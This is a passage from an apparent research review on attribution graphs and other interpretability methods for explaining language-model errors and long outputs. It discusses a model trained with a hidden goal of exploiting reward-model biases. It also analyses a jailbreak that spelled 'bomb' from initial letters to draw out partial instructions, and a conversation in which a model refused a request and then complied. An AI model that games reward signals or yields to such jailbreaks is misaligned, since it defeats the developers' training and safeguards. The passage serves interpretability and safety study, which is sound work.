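There is some transfer between Boolean expressions and arithmetic, which have a similar format, but little or no transfer to or from word problems. Two of the scores are below 50, which is worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns in the graph.

Another possible explanation is the measures themselves. In an invented example, correct steps have about 800 active features in arithmetic and about 1,500 in word problems, and incorrect steps have about 100 more in each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic might set its threshold at 850 and give every word-problem step the same high score.

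Training on all three tasks largely restored the scores for arithmetic and word problems. This doesn't settle the question either, because a set of decision trees can use the same measures to identify the task and then apply a separate rule for each task.

Probes again gave different results. Sun and colleagues found that probes trained on simple addition generalized well to GSM8K problems that involve only addition. This test is easier because the operation stays the same, but the result suggests that errors can share something that a graph's summary statistics don't capture. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used probes to predict how a model would assess its own answers. A probe trained on a sentence-comparison task scored 93 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia scored only 59 on sentence comparison.

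*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the graph classifier, though it shares an author with the original. It applied the method to individual lines of code written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, with labels from GPT-4o. The classifier scored 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++, while the best baseline for each language scored between 51 and 59. The baselines didn't include a trained probe.

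Classifiers trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 53 and 62. He et al. call this robust and take it as evidence of universal patterns, but they compare these scores only with a baseline that uses the probability of the most likely token. On C++, another baseline scored 59.1, above the classifier trained on Python (57.1) and almost level with the one trained on Java (59.3). The code results are therefore consistent with the original study's finding that these classifiers transfer poorly.

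Both studies also plotted the measures in two dimensions. In the original, incorrect steps formed a dense group inside a wider spread of correct ones, and Zhao and colleagues infer that only correct reasoning reaches some regions. However, correct steps outnumbered incorrect ones by at least 14 to 1, so they would probably spread more widely anyway. The code study found the reverse arrangement, with correct lines in a dense group inside a wider spread of incorrect ones, but He and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier result.

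### Two corrected steps

Zhao and colleagues report two cases in which they corrected an error by changing a single feature:

| Expression | Incorrect step | Change to a multiplication feature | New step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7*((5+9)+7)) | 7 * 14 = 98, before adding the other 7 | Set to zero | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| (-(5+(4*9))) | −1 − 41 = −42 | Increased | −1 * 41 = −41 |

In both cases, the model went on to give the correct final answer.

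The researchers chose the cases by hand and call the experiments exploratory. In the first case, the classifier flagged the step, and the classifier's most important measures indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers looked through the graph and found a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. In the second, they say the analysis suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. None of the classifier's inputs identifies a feature by its meaning, so the researchers must have supplied that interpretation.

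These experiments show that the two features can change what the model writes next. The paper gives no success rate over a larger set of errors, so it's unclear how often such a correction works. It also doesn't compare the two features with others, which would show whether the classifier helped to find the right one.

The first correction also does little to explain the mistake. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next token, so setting a multiplication feature to zero nearly blocks the model from multiplying. The model then did the addition, the obvious alternative. We still don't know why it started to multiply too early. The same change might well have introduced an error on a step where multiplication was right.

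He and colleagues also give one example from code. When they suppressed a feature they describe as "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct update in a binary search, "high = mid - 1" instead of "high = mid". They also mention successes from strengthening features, but don't say how many attempts they made.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

A measure that tends to differ between correct and incorrect steps is enough to predict errors, but explaining an error requires identifying what went wrong on that particular step and what would have prevented it. For example, two steps could get the same error score because both graphs are unusually dense, even though the model applied the operations in the wrong order in one and misread a minus sign in the other.

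The measure may not be connected to the cause of the errors. Yuan and colleagues' probe scored 95 at predicting wrong solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, but it did about as well as random choice at picking among several solutions to the same problem. This suggests that much of its success came from telling hard problems from easy ones. A similar test for graph statistics would compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same step.

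Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct errors by removing the direction the probe had found, asking the model to revise solutions the probe flagged, and copying activity from correct solutions into new attempts. None of these methods worked reliably, and the team concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". This conclusion is somewhat too strong. Copying activity sometimes reduced accuracy to zero, which shows that the method damaged the model's output but doesn't show that the signal has no effect on reasoning. In one test, removing the probe's direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on a small set of problems.

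A better starting point for an explanation is the token where the solution first goes wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find this token and an alternative that puts the model back on a correct path. They trace the difference between the two tokens' scores, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. Their graphs use the model's internal states instead of transcoder features, but researchers could trace the same difference in an attribution graph.

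The method requires a clear alternative token. Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair for only 41% of the failures they collected on math problems, and for about 20% or less on their other three benchmarks. Even with a suitable pair, the results were informative in only some cases.

Knowing how a model gets a task right may not help much either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits, the parts of a model identified as carrying out a task. Most preserved the model's correct behaviour but didn't adequately reproduce its errors.

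### How error nodes and frozen attention affect the score

Reconstruction error can hide the cause of a mistake from the classifier, but it can also help the classifier detect the mistake. The transcoder is probably less accurate on unusual text, where the model may also make more mistakes. Because the influence of error nodes is one of the classifier's inputs, the classifier could use the transcoder's inaccuracy to predict mistakes. But if reconstruction error and mistakes do rise together, the graphs would explain least about the steps most likely to be wrong.

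He and colleagues measure the ratio of error-node influence to feature influence, and interpret a high ratio as a sign that the model is relying on "opaque heuristics". But the ratio would be just as high if the model had done a sound calculation that the transcoder had no features for.

Zhao and colleagues tested a second set of transcoders, further trained on chat conversations. The scores changed by less than two points on each task. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the chat training, but both sets had the same design and learned most of their features from the same text.

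*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares the graphs of correct and incorrect answers that a model gives after looking up documents. One of its measures is the longest path in the graph, which it treats as a sign of multi-step reasoning, but path length also depends on whether the transcoders are per-layer or cross-layer. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise compares path depth and other measures for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. The average differences it reports between the two groups may be too small to classify a single answer.

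Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attends to the wrong number in a step, such as the price of a pencil instead of the price of a pen. The classifier could still react to the effects of the wrong price on later features. Choosing the right numbers is a large part of solving a word problem, so this limitation might be one reason for the lower score on GSM8K, but the study doesn't separate misread numbers from miscalculations.

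Researchers have begun to give step classifiers direct information about attention. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the attention between tokens as a separate graph and adds measures of that graph's curvature, a geometric property, to the inputs of four step-by-step verifiers.

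## Explaining outputs hundreds of tokens long

Zhao and colleagues traced each step of a solution from the step's last token. This rule suits a classifier because nobody has to judge which token matters, but a researcher explaining one answer has to make that judgment. An attribution graph covers only one token, so the choice determines which part of the answer the graph can explain.

### One word for a whole verse

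Lindsey and colleagues faced this choice with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The training began with invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. According to the documents, reward models favour odd habits, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Later training rewarded the model for some of these habits but never directly for the extra verses, which the model began writing anyway.

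When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one line and then added a verse that starts "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". The researchers traced a graph from "And", in which features for reward-model biases combine with features for poetry to activate features for adding a note to a text that seems finished. Some of these promote "And now". The reward-model bias features seem to be active in almost any conversation with a user.

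Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of such a "meta-poem" from about 48% to 12%. It also raised the probability that the model would end its turn after its one line from 23% to 73%.

This explains well why the model kept writing after it had finished the poem, but it explains much less about the verse. "And now" could equally introduce a joke or a second poem, and the verse becomes self-referential only at "this task". A graph traced from "task" might lead back to the bias features, or it might show only that "a rhyme about" needs a topic and that the user's request was the nearest one. Explaining how the model rhymed "divine" with "line" would require more graphs.

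The graph doesn't cover every meta-poem either. Before steering, "And" had a probability of 32%, so at least a third of the 48% must be verses that start with another word.

Another habit of the same model shows more clearly how much depends on the target token. After listing some top law schools, the model abruptly told the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witnessed a crime. Out of 50 continuations sampled from the same point, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote. The researchers traced the first word of the advice, "Remember", and found features for both reporting to the authorities and voting. "Remember" could begin either piece of advice, so the graph can explain why the model changed the subject but not why it chose crime over voting. A graph from "witness" would be a better place to look. (Suppressing the bias features nearly eliminated both kinds of advice.)

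### When the method fails

The *Biology* paper has a list headed "When Do Our Methods Not Work?", and the lack of a single decisive token comes first:

| Kind of case | Why the graph gives little insight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning without a single "crux" token | Each graph covers one output token, while the reasoning may span sentences or paragraphs |
| Long prompts | The researchers hadn't scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can produce more complicated graphs |
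| Long internal reasoning chains | Tracing loses information at each step, and the errors compound |
| Obscure names or disguised language | The transcoder probably has no features for them, so error nodes dominate |
| Why the model did *not* do something | Graphs leave out inactive features |
| An answer copied from the prompt | The graph shows only an edge from the earlier word to the output |

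"Internal reasoning" here means the steps a model computes while producing one token, not the reasoning it writes down. A model that writes out its intermediate results may need fewer internal steps for each token, but researchers then have more tokens to explain.

The limit on prompt length also applies to long answers. When a graph starts from the 300th token of an answer, its input includes the previous 299 tokens as well as the user's message. So even a short question can lead to a graph whose input is well over the hundred tokens that Lindsey and colleagues could handle.

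Reading the graphs also takes time. The published graphs are heavily pruned and already labelled, but an unlabelled graph ten times the size can take one of the researchers over an hour to work through. At one graph per token and an hour per graph, a 300-token answer would take about seven and a half 40-hour weeks, before anyone tried to connect the graphs.

### How fast a graph grows

The largest transcoder for Haiku had about 235 active features on an average token. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, kept at most the 7,500 most influential features in a graph. Combining the two figures gives a rough idea of how quickly length becomes a problem:

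| Length of the text | Active features | Possible pairs of features | Share kept under a cap of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 276 million | 32% |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 27.6 billion | 3% |

This is only an illustration, because the 235 comes from a cross-layer transcoder for Haiku and the cap comes from graphs of Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders. Many pairs also can't have an edge, since features affect only later layers and can't affect earlier tokens. But this rules out a similar share of pairs at both lengths, so ten times the text still allows about a hundred times as many edges.

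Memory is one reason for the cap. A table with four bytes for every ordered pair of features would take about 2 gigabytes for the shorter text and about 220 for the longer one. Hanna and Ameisen also consider the features beyond the cap unlikely to be important. That seems reasonable for short prompts, whose graphs took them between a few seconds and a minute or two to compute. It is less certain when the cap removes 97% of the features, although the remaining 3% would carry far more than 3% of the influence.

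Other projects set similar limits. In *CodeCircuit*, He and colleagues capped their graphs at 8,192 features and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, so their results on code come from fairly short programs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a cap of 7,500, and a graph for a simple question about an image still took 20 minutes on an H100 processor.

The part of a graph that matters may grow more slowly than the table suggests. Lindsey and colleagues often found that, after pruning, only the final token position had nodes in every layer, while earlier positions had nodes only in the early layers. In these cases, the model seems to collect information from the earlier text and then do most of its computation at the last position. They also often saw the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar edges each time. Merging those copies would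 shrink the graph without losing much information.

### The break at each written token

Even with unlimited memory, each graph would treat the tokens the model has already written as given, just like the user's words. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, the plan affected the last word partly through the words leading up to it, and the graph traced back from "rabbit" leaves out that route.

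Before pruning, a program could merge two graphs from the same response, because they agree on all the features and edges they share. They agree because the model reads from left to right, so new text doesn't change the activations at earlier positions. Pruning complicates the merge because it keeps only the nodes that matter for each graph's own target.

It is hard to link the first graph's output node to the next graph's input, because an edge is supposed to measure how much one node raises another's value, and a written token has no value to raise. Suppose the model always writes its most likely token. Raising the score of "7" changes nothing if "7" already has the highest score. If a change gives "8" the highest score instead, everything after it may be different, including the features and attention patterns, and the old graph would then describe a text that the model would no longer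 have written.

Probabilities offer a way around this. The chance of a final answer is a sum over the tokens v that the model could write next:

P(answer) = sum over v of P(v | text so far) × P(answer | text so far, then v)

In a hypothetical example, a model partway through a calculation has a 90% chance of writing "7" and a 10% chance of writing "8". Its chance of reaching the answer 21 is 95% after "7" and 5% after "8", so the overall chance of 21 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. If suppressing a feature at this token alone lowers the chance of "7" to 60%, the chance of 21 falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. The feature therefore accounts for 27 percentage points of the final answer's probability through its effect on this token.

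An attribution graph can suggest which features favour "7" over "8", but if the model wrote "7", the graph doesn't show what would have followed "8". Researchers have to run the model to find out. Even two plausible choices at each of 300 tokens would give about 10^90 possible texts, so they can only test a sample.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes a smaller step towards joined graphs. It traces selected tokens from a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence, but each graph still depends on which tokens the method selects.

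### One response in several graphs

Lindsey and colleagues joined several graphs by hand in their study of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The prompt asked Haiku to combine the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, began a sentence of instructions, and only then refused. The researchers traced graphs from several tokens of this 33-word response:

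| Token traced | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| "BOMB" | Features that each supply some of the letters, but no sign that the model has recognized the word |
| "To" | Features for explosives and for giving instructions, but none for making explosives |
| "make a bomb" | Mostly copying and grammar |
| "However" | Features for making a bomb, active on the model's own words, which activate features for harmful requests |

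The graphs, read in order, explain the delay. Haiku put the word together letter by letter and had no representation of it until it had written the word. Even then, it didn't connect the word with the request for instructions until it had restated that request.

Here, information entered the computation through written tokens, at the point where one graph ends and the next begins. The researchers made that link by reading the text, and they also tested it. They activated a feature for making a bomb, which normally became active only later in the response, on the token "BOMB" at ten times its later strength. This could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features instead raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most, so the result wasn't just an effect of strongly activating any feature related to bombs.

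The graphs still missed a key mechanism. Features for the start of a new sentence promote "However", which suggests that Haiku's refusal was delayed until the sentence ended. When the researchers switched these features off with attention patterns frozen, Haiku still refused, starting directly with "I". When they let the attention patterns change, it continued giving the instructions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the important step happens in attention, which their graphs don't explain.

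This response was short and had an obvious turning point. A page of mathematical working may have dozens of places where the model could have continued differently, with no word to mark the important one.

### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, often write "Wait" and then go back over what they have done. This gives researchers one conspicuous word to explain. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced it after about 1,100 tokens of working, far more than Lindsey and colleagues could handle.

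They made this feasible by explaining less. Their reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer. Their transcoder adapter learns only what the extra training changed:

base MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ reasoning model's MLP(x)

The difference is much simpler than the whole layer, so few features are needed. The adapter in the case study had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, with an average of 1.4 active per layer per token. That comes to about 39 active features per token and about 43,000 over 1,100 tokens. At 235 per token, the same text would have had nearly 260,000.

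The adapted model also works without constant correction. It predicts a different token from the reasoning model about one time in ten, and it can write coherently for thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore have it write the solution itself, so the graph needs no error nodes. But the graph then explains why the adapted model wrote "Wait", which may not be why the original reasoning model wrote it.

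Edges in this graph also differ from those in an ordinary attribution graph, because they include effects that pass through the base model's MLP layers as well as those that travel directly along the residual stream. The researchers used relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit for an output backwards through a network, including its nonlinear parts. If a feature adds 1 to another feature directly and 3 more through a base MLP, the edge is 4, and the graph doesn't show what the MLP did. In an ordinary attribution graph, the 3 would pass through other features that a researcher could inspect.

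The problem, from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9 × (b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. The model stated this answer and then wrote "Wait".

The largest contributions to "Wait" come from hesitation output features, which directly promote words such as "wait", rather than from features representing doubt about the answer. Few other adapter features feed into these hesitation features. Some of their input comes from template features, which are active on the formatting around the user's message, and the rest comes directly from the tokens. Earlier hesitation words also promote "Wait", probably because the base model tends to continue patterns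 it has already seen.

The "70" contributes almost nothing, and no adapter feature in the graph seems to check the answer or express uncertainty. The researchers found similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt apparently confused it.

To test this account over whole responses, they identified 4,812 hesitation output features and 811 template features, together about 2.4% of the adapter. They removed these from the adapter, and separately added them to a hybrid model, which has the reasoning model's attention layers but the base model's MLPs:

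| Model | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid model | almost none |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the removal results prove little by themselves, because they had picked most of these features for promoting hesitation words. The addition results are better evidence because adding both groups together had far more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the edges between the groups in the graph.

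Removing both groups also shortened responses by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four sets of problems and fell from 26% to 20% on the AIME problems. On those three sets, the model's hesitation seems to have added length without adding correct answers. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly lowered its accuracy, so the finding isn't confined to the adapted model.

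The graph explains why this model writes "Wait" so readily, but not why it writes it at this point. The template features are active on the same formatting in every conversation, so they can't distinguish the end of a solution from the middle of a calculation. The timing must depend on the text, which influences the hesitation features through the base model, and the graph treats the base model only as connections between features. If the base model could already recognize a finished or doubtful answer, the reasoning model could use that ability without an adapter feature for it. Hu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that reasoning training reuses the base model's representations.

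The missing contribution from "70" is more informative than the missing adapter features, because the edges include effects through the base MLPs. But a check could also work by changing where attention heads attend, as Haiku's check of 18+5=23 seems to. The adapter doesn't explain changes to the attention layers, and the hybrid model shows only that the attention-layer changes aren't enough to produce the reasoning behaviour without the MLP changes.

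### Resampling and masking whole sentences

Researchers can avoid having to choose a token by testing a whole sentence. In resampling, a researcher cuts the text just before the sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the final answers with those it gives when the sentence is kept. Hu and colleagues cite *Thought Branches* by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) as an example of resampling with reasoning models. Masking keeps the text but stops later tokens from attending to the sentence. Maar and colleagues masked single tokens when they blocked attention to the end of a couplet's first line.

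In their jailbreak study, Lindsey and colleagues sampled Haiku's continuations from several points in its response. Just after Haiku had written "To make a bomb," it had about a 5% chance of refusing. One word later, about 30% of its continuations avoided giving specific instructions. Once it had named the first ingredient, it was almost certain to keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence. These figures show when the response could still change, which no single graph could show.

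Resampling measures the effect on the final answer directly, so transcoder errors and frozen attention patterns can't distort the measurement. It also deals with the break at written tokens, because the model writes a new continuation. But it treats the model as a black box, so it could show that a sentence about divisors of 56 raises the chance of the right answer by 40 percentage points without showing how the model uses that sentence.

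A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may leave out a sentence but make the same point two lines later. The answer then stays the same even though the point was essential. Masking can detect that the model used the original sentence, but it puts the model in a situation that never arises in normal use, and later sentences may already repeat the masked sentence's content.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Testing each of 50 sentences with 100 continuations of 1,000 tokens requires generating 5 million tokens, and comparing two sets of 100 answers still leaves a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Resampling is practical on a small model, though, and it could help a researcher choose which sentence to study with an attribution graph.

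Other methods trace a piece of output to passages in a long input. *Tokengeist* (2026) lists several, including TracLLM and AttnTrace, and criticizes them for treating the whole context as flat input for a single response. It studies conversations with AI agents, where a passage may depend on an earlier response that itself depended on something earlier. Tracing such a chain would connect text across several responses but would not explain the computation inside the model.

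### One node for a whole turn

Researchers can also make the graph coarser. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the model) and trains a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A feature gets one node per turn and layer, however long the turn is. With four layers and 128 active features in each, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

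Averaging over a turn removes what varies from word to word and keeps what the words share, such as topic or tone. For example, a model wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). Ordinary features for this sentence were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind.

The main case study is a 14-turn conversation in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused a request, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. Der and colleagues then picked out a path by hand. It runs from features for AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to a feature for repetitive text. When they did the same with ordinary features, the path led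 to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which made no sense as an explanation.

The turn-averaged path is more plausible but unproven. It comes from one conversation, and the graph doesn't show why detecting an attempt to override the rules should make a model repeat itself. The researchers also changed features in 300 other conversations and measured the effect on later features. The edges nearly always had the right sign, but their sizes matched the measured effects less closely than with ordinary features, and the match was worse in longer conversations. The test didn't measure effects on what the model wrote.

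Another experiment used a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph always had a larger share of the influence than it did with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When the user asked for 347 × 28, the share for the paragraph about showing mathematical working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. That is still below the 8.3% each paragraph would have if the influence were split equally, so nobody could have picked out that paragraph from the graph alone.

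Turn-averaging would also mostly erase details such as a rhyme, a digit or the word "Wait", which most of the math and poetry cases depend on. The features reconstruct the average of a turn well, with a normalized error of about 0.10, but their error on individual tokens is 1.80, worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would score 1.

Der and colleagues' nested design keeps both levels by training some features on the average and the full set on individual tokens. It had the highest replacement and completeness scores of the three designs they compared. Surprisingly, all three designs scored higher as conversations grew from two to six turns. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens may account for less of the influence, but the researchers haven't tested either explanation.
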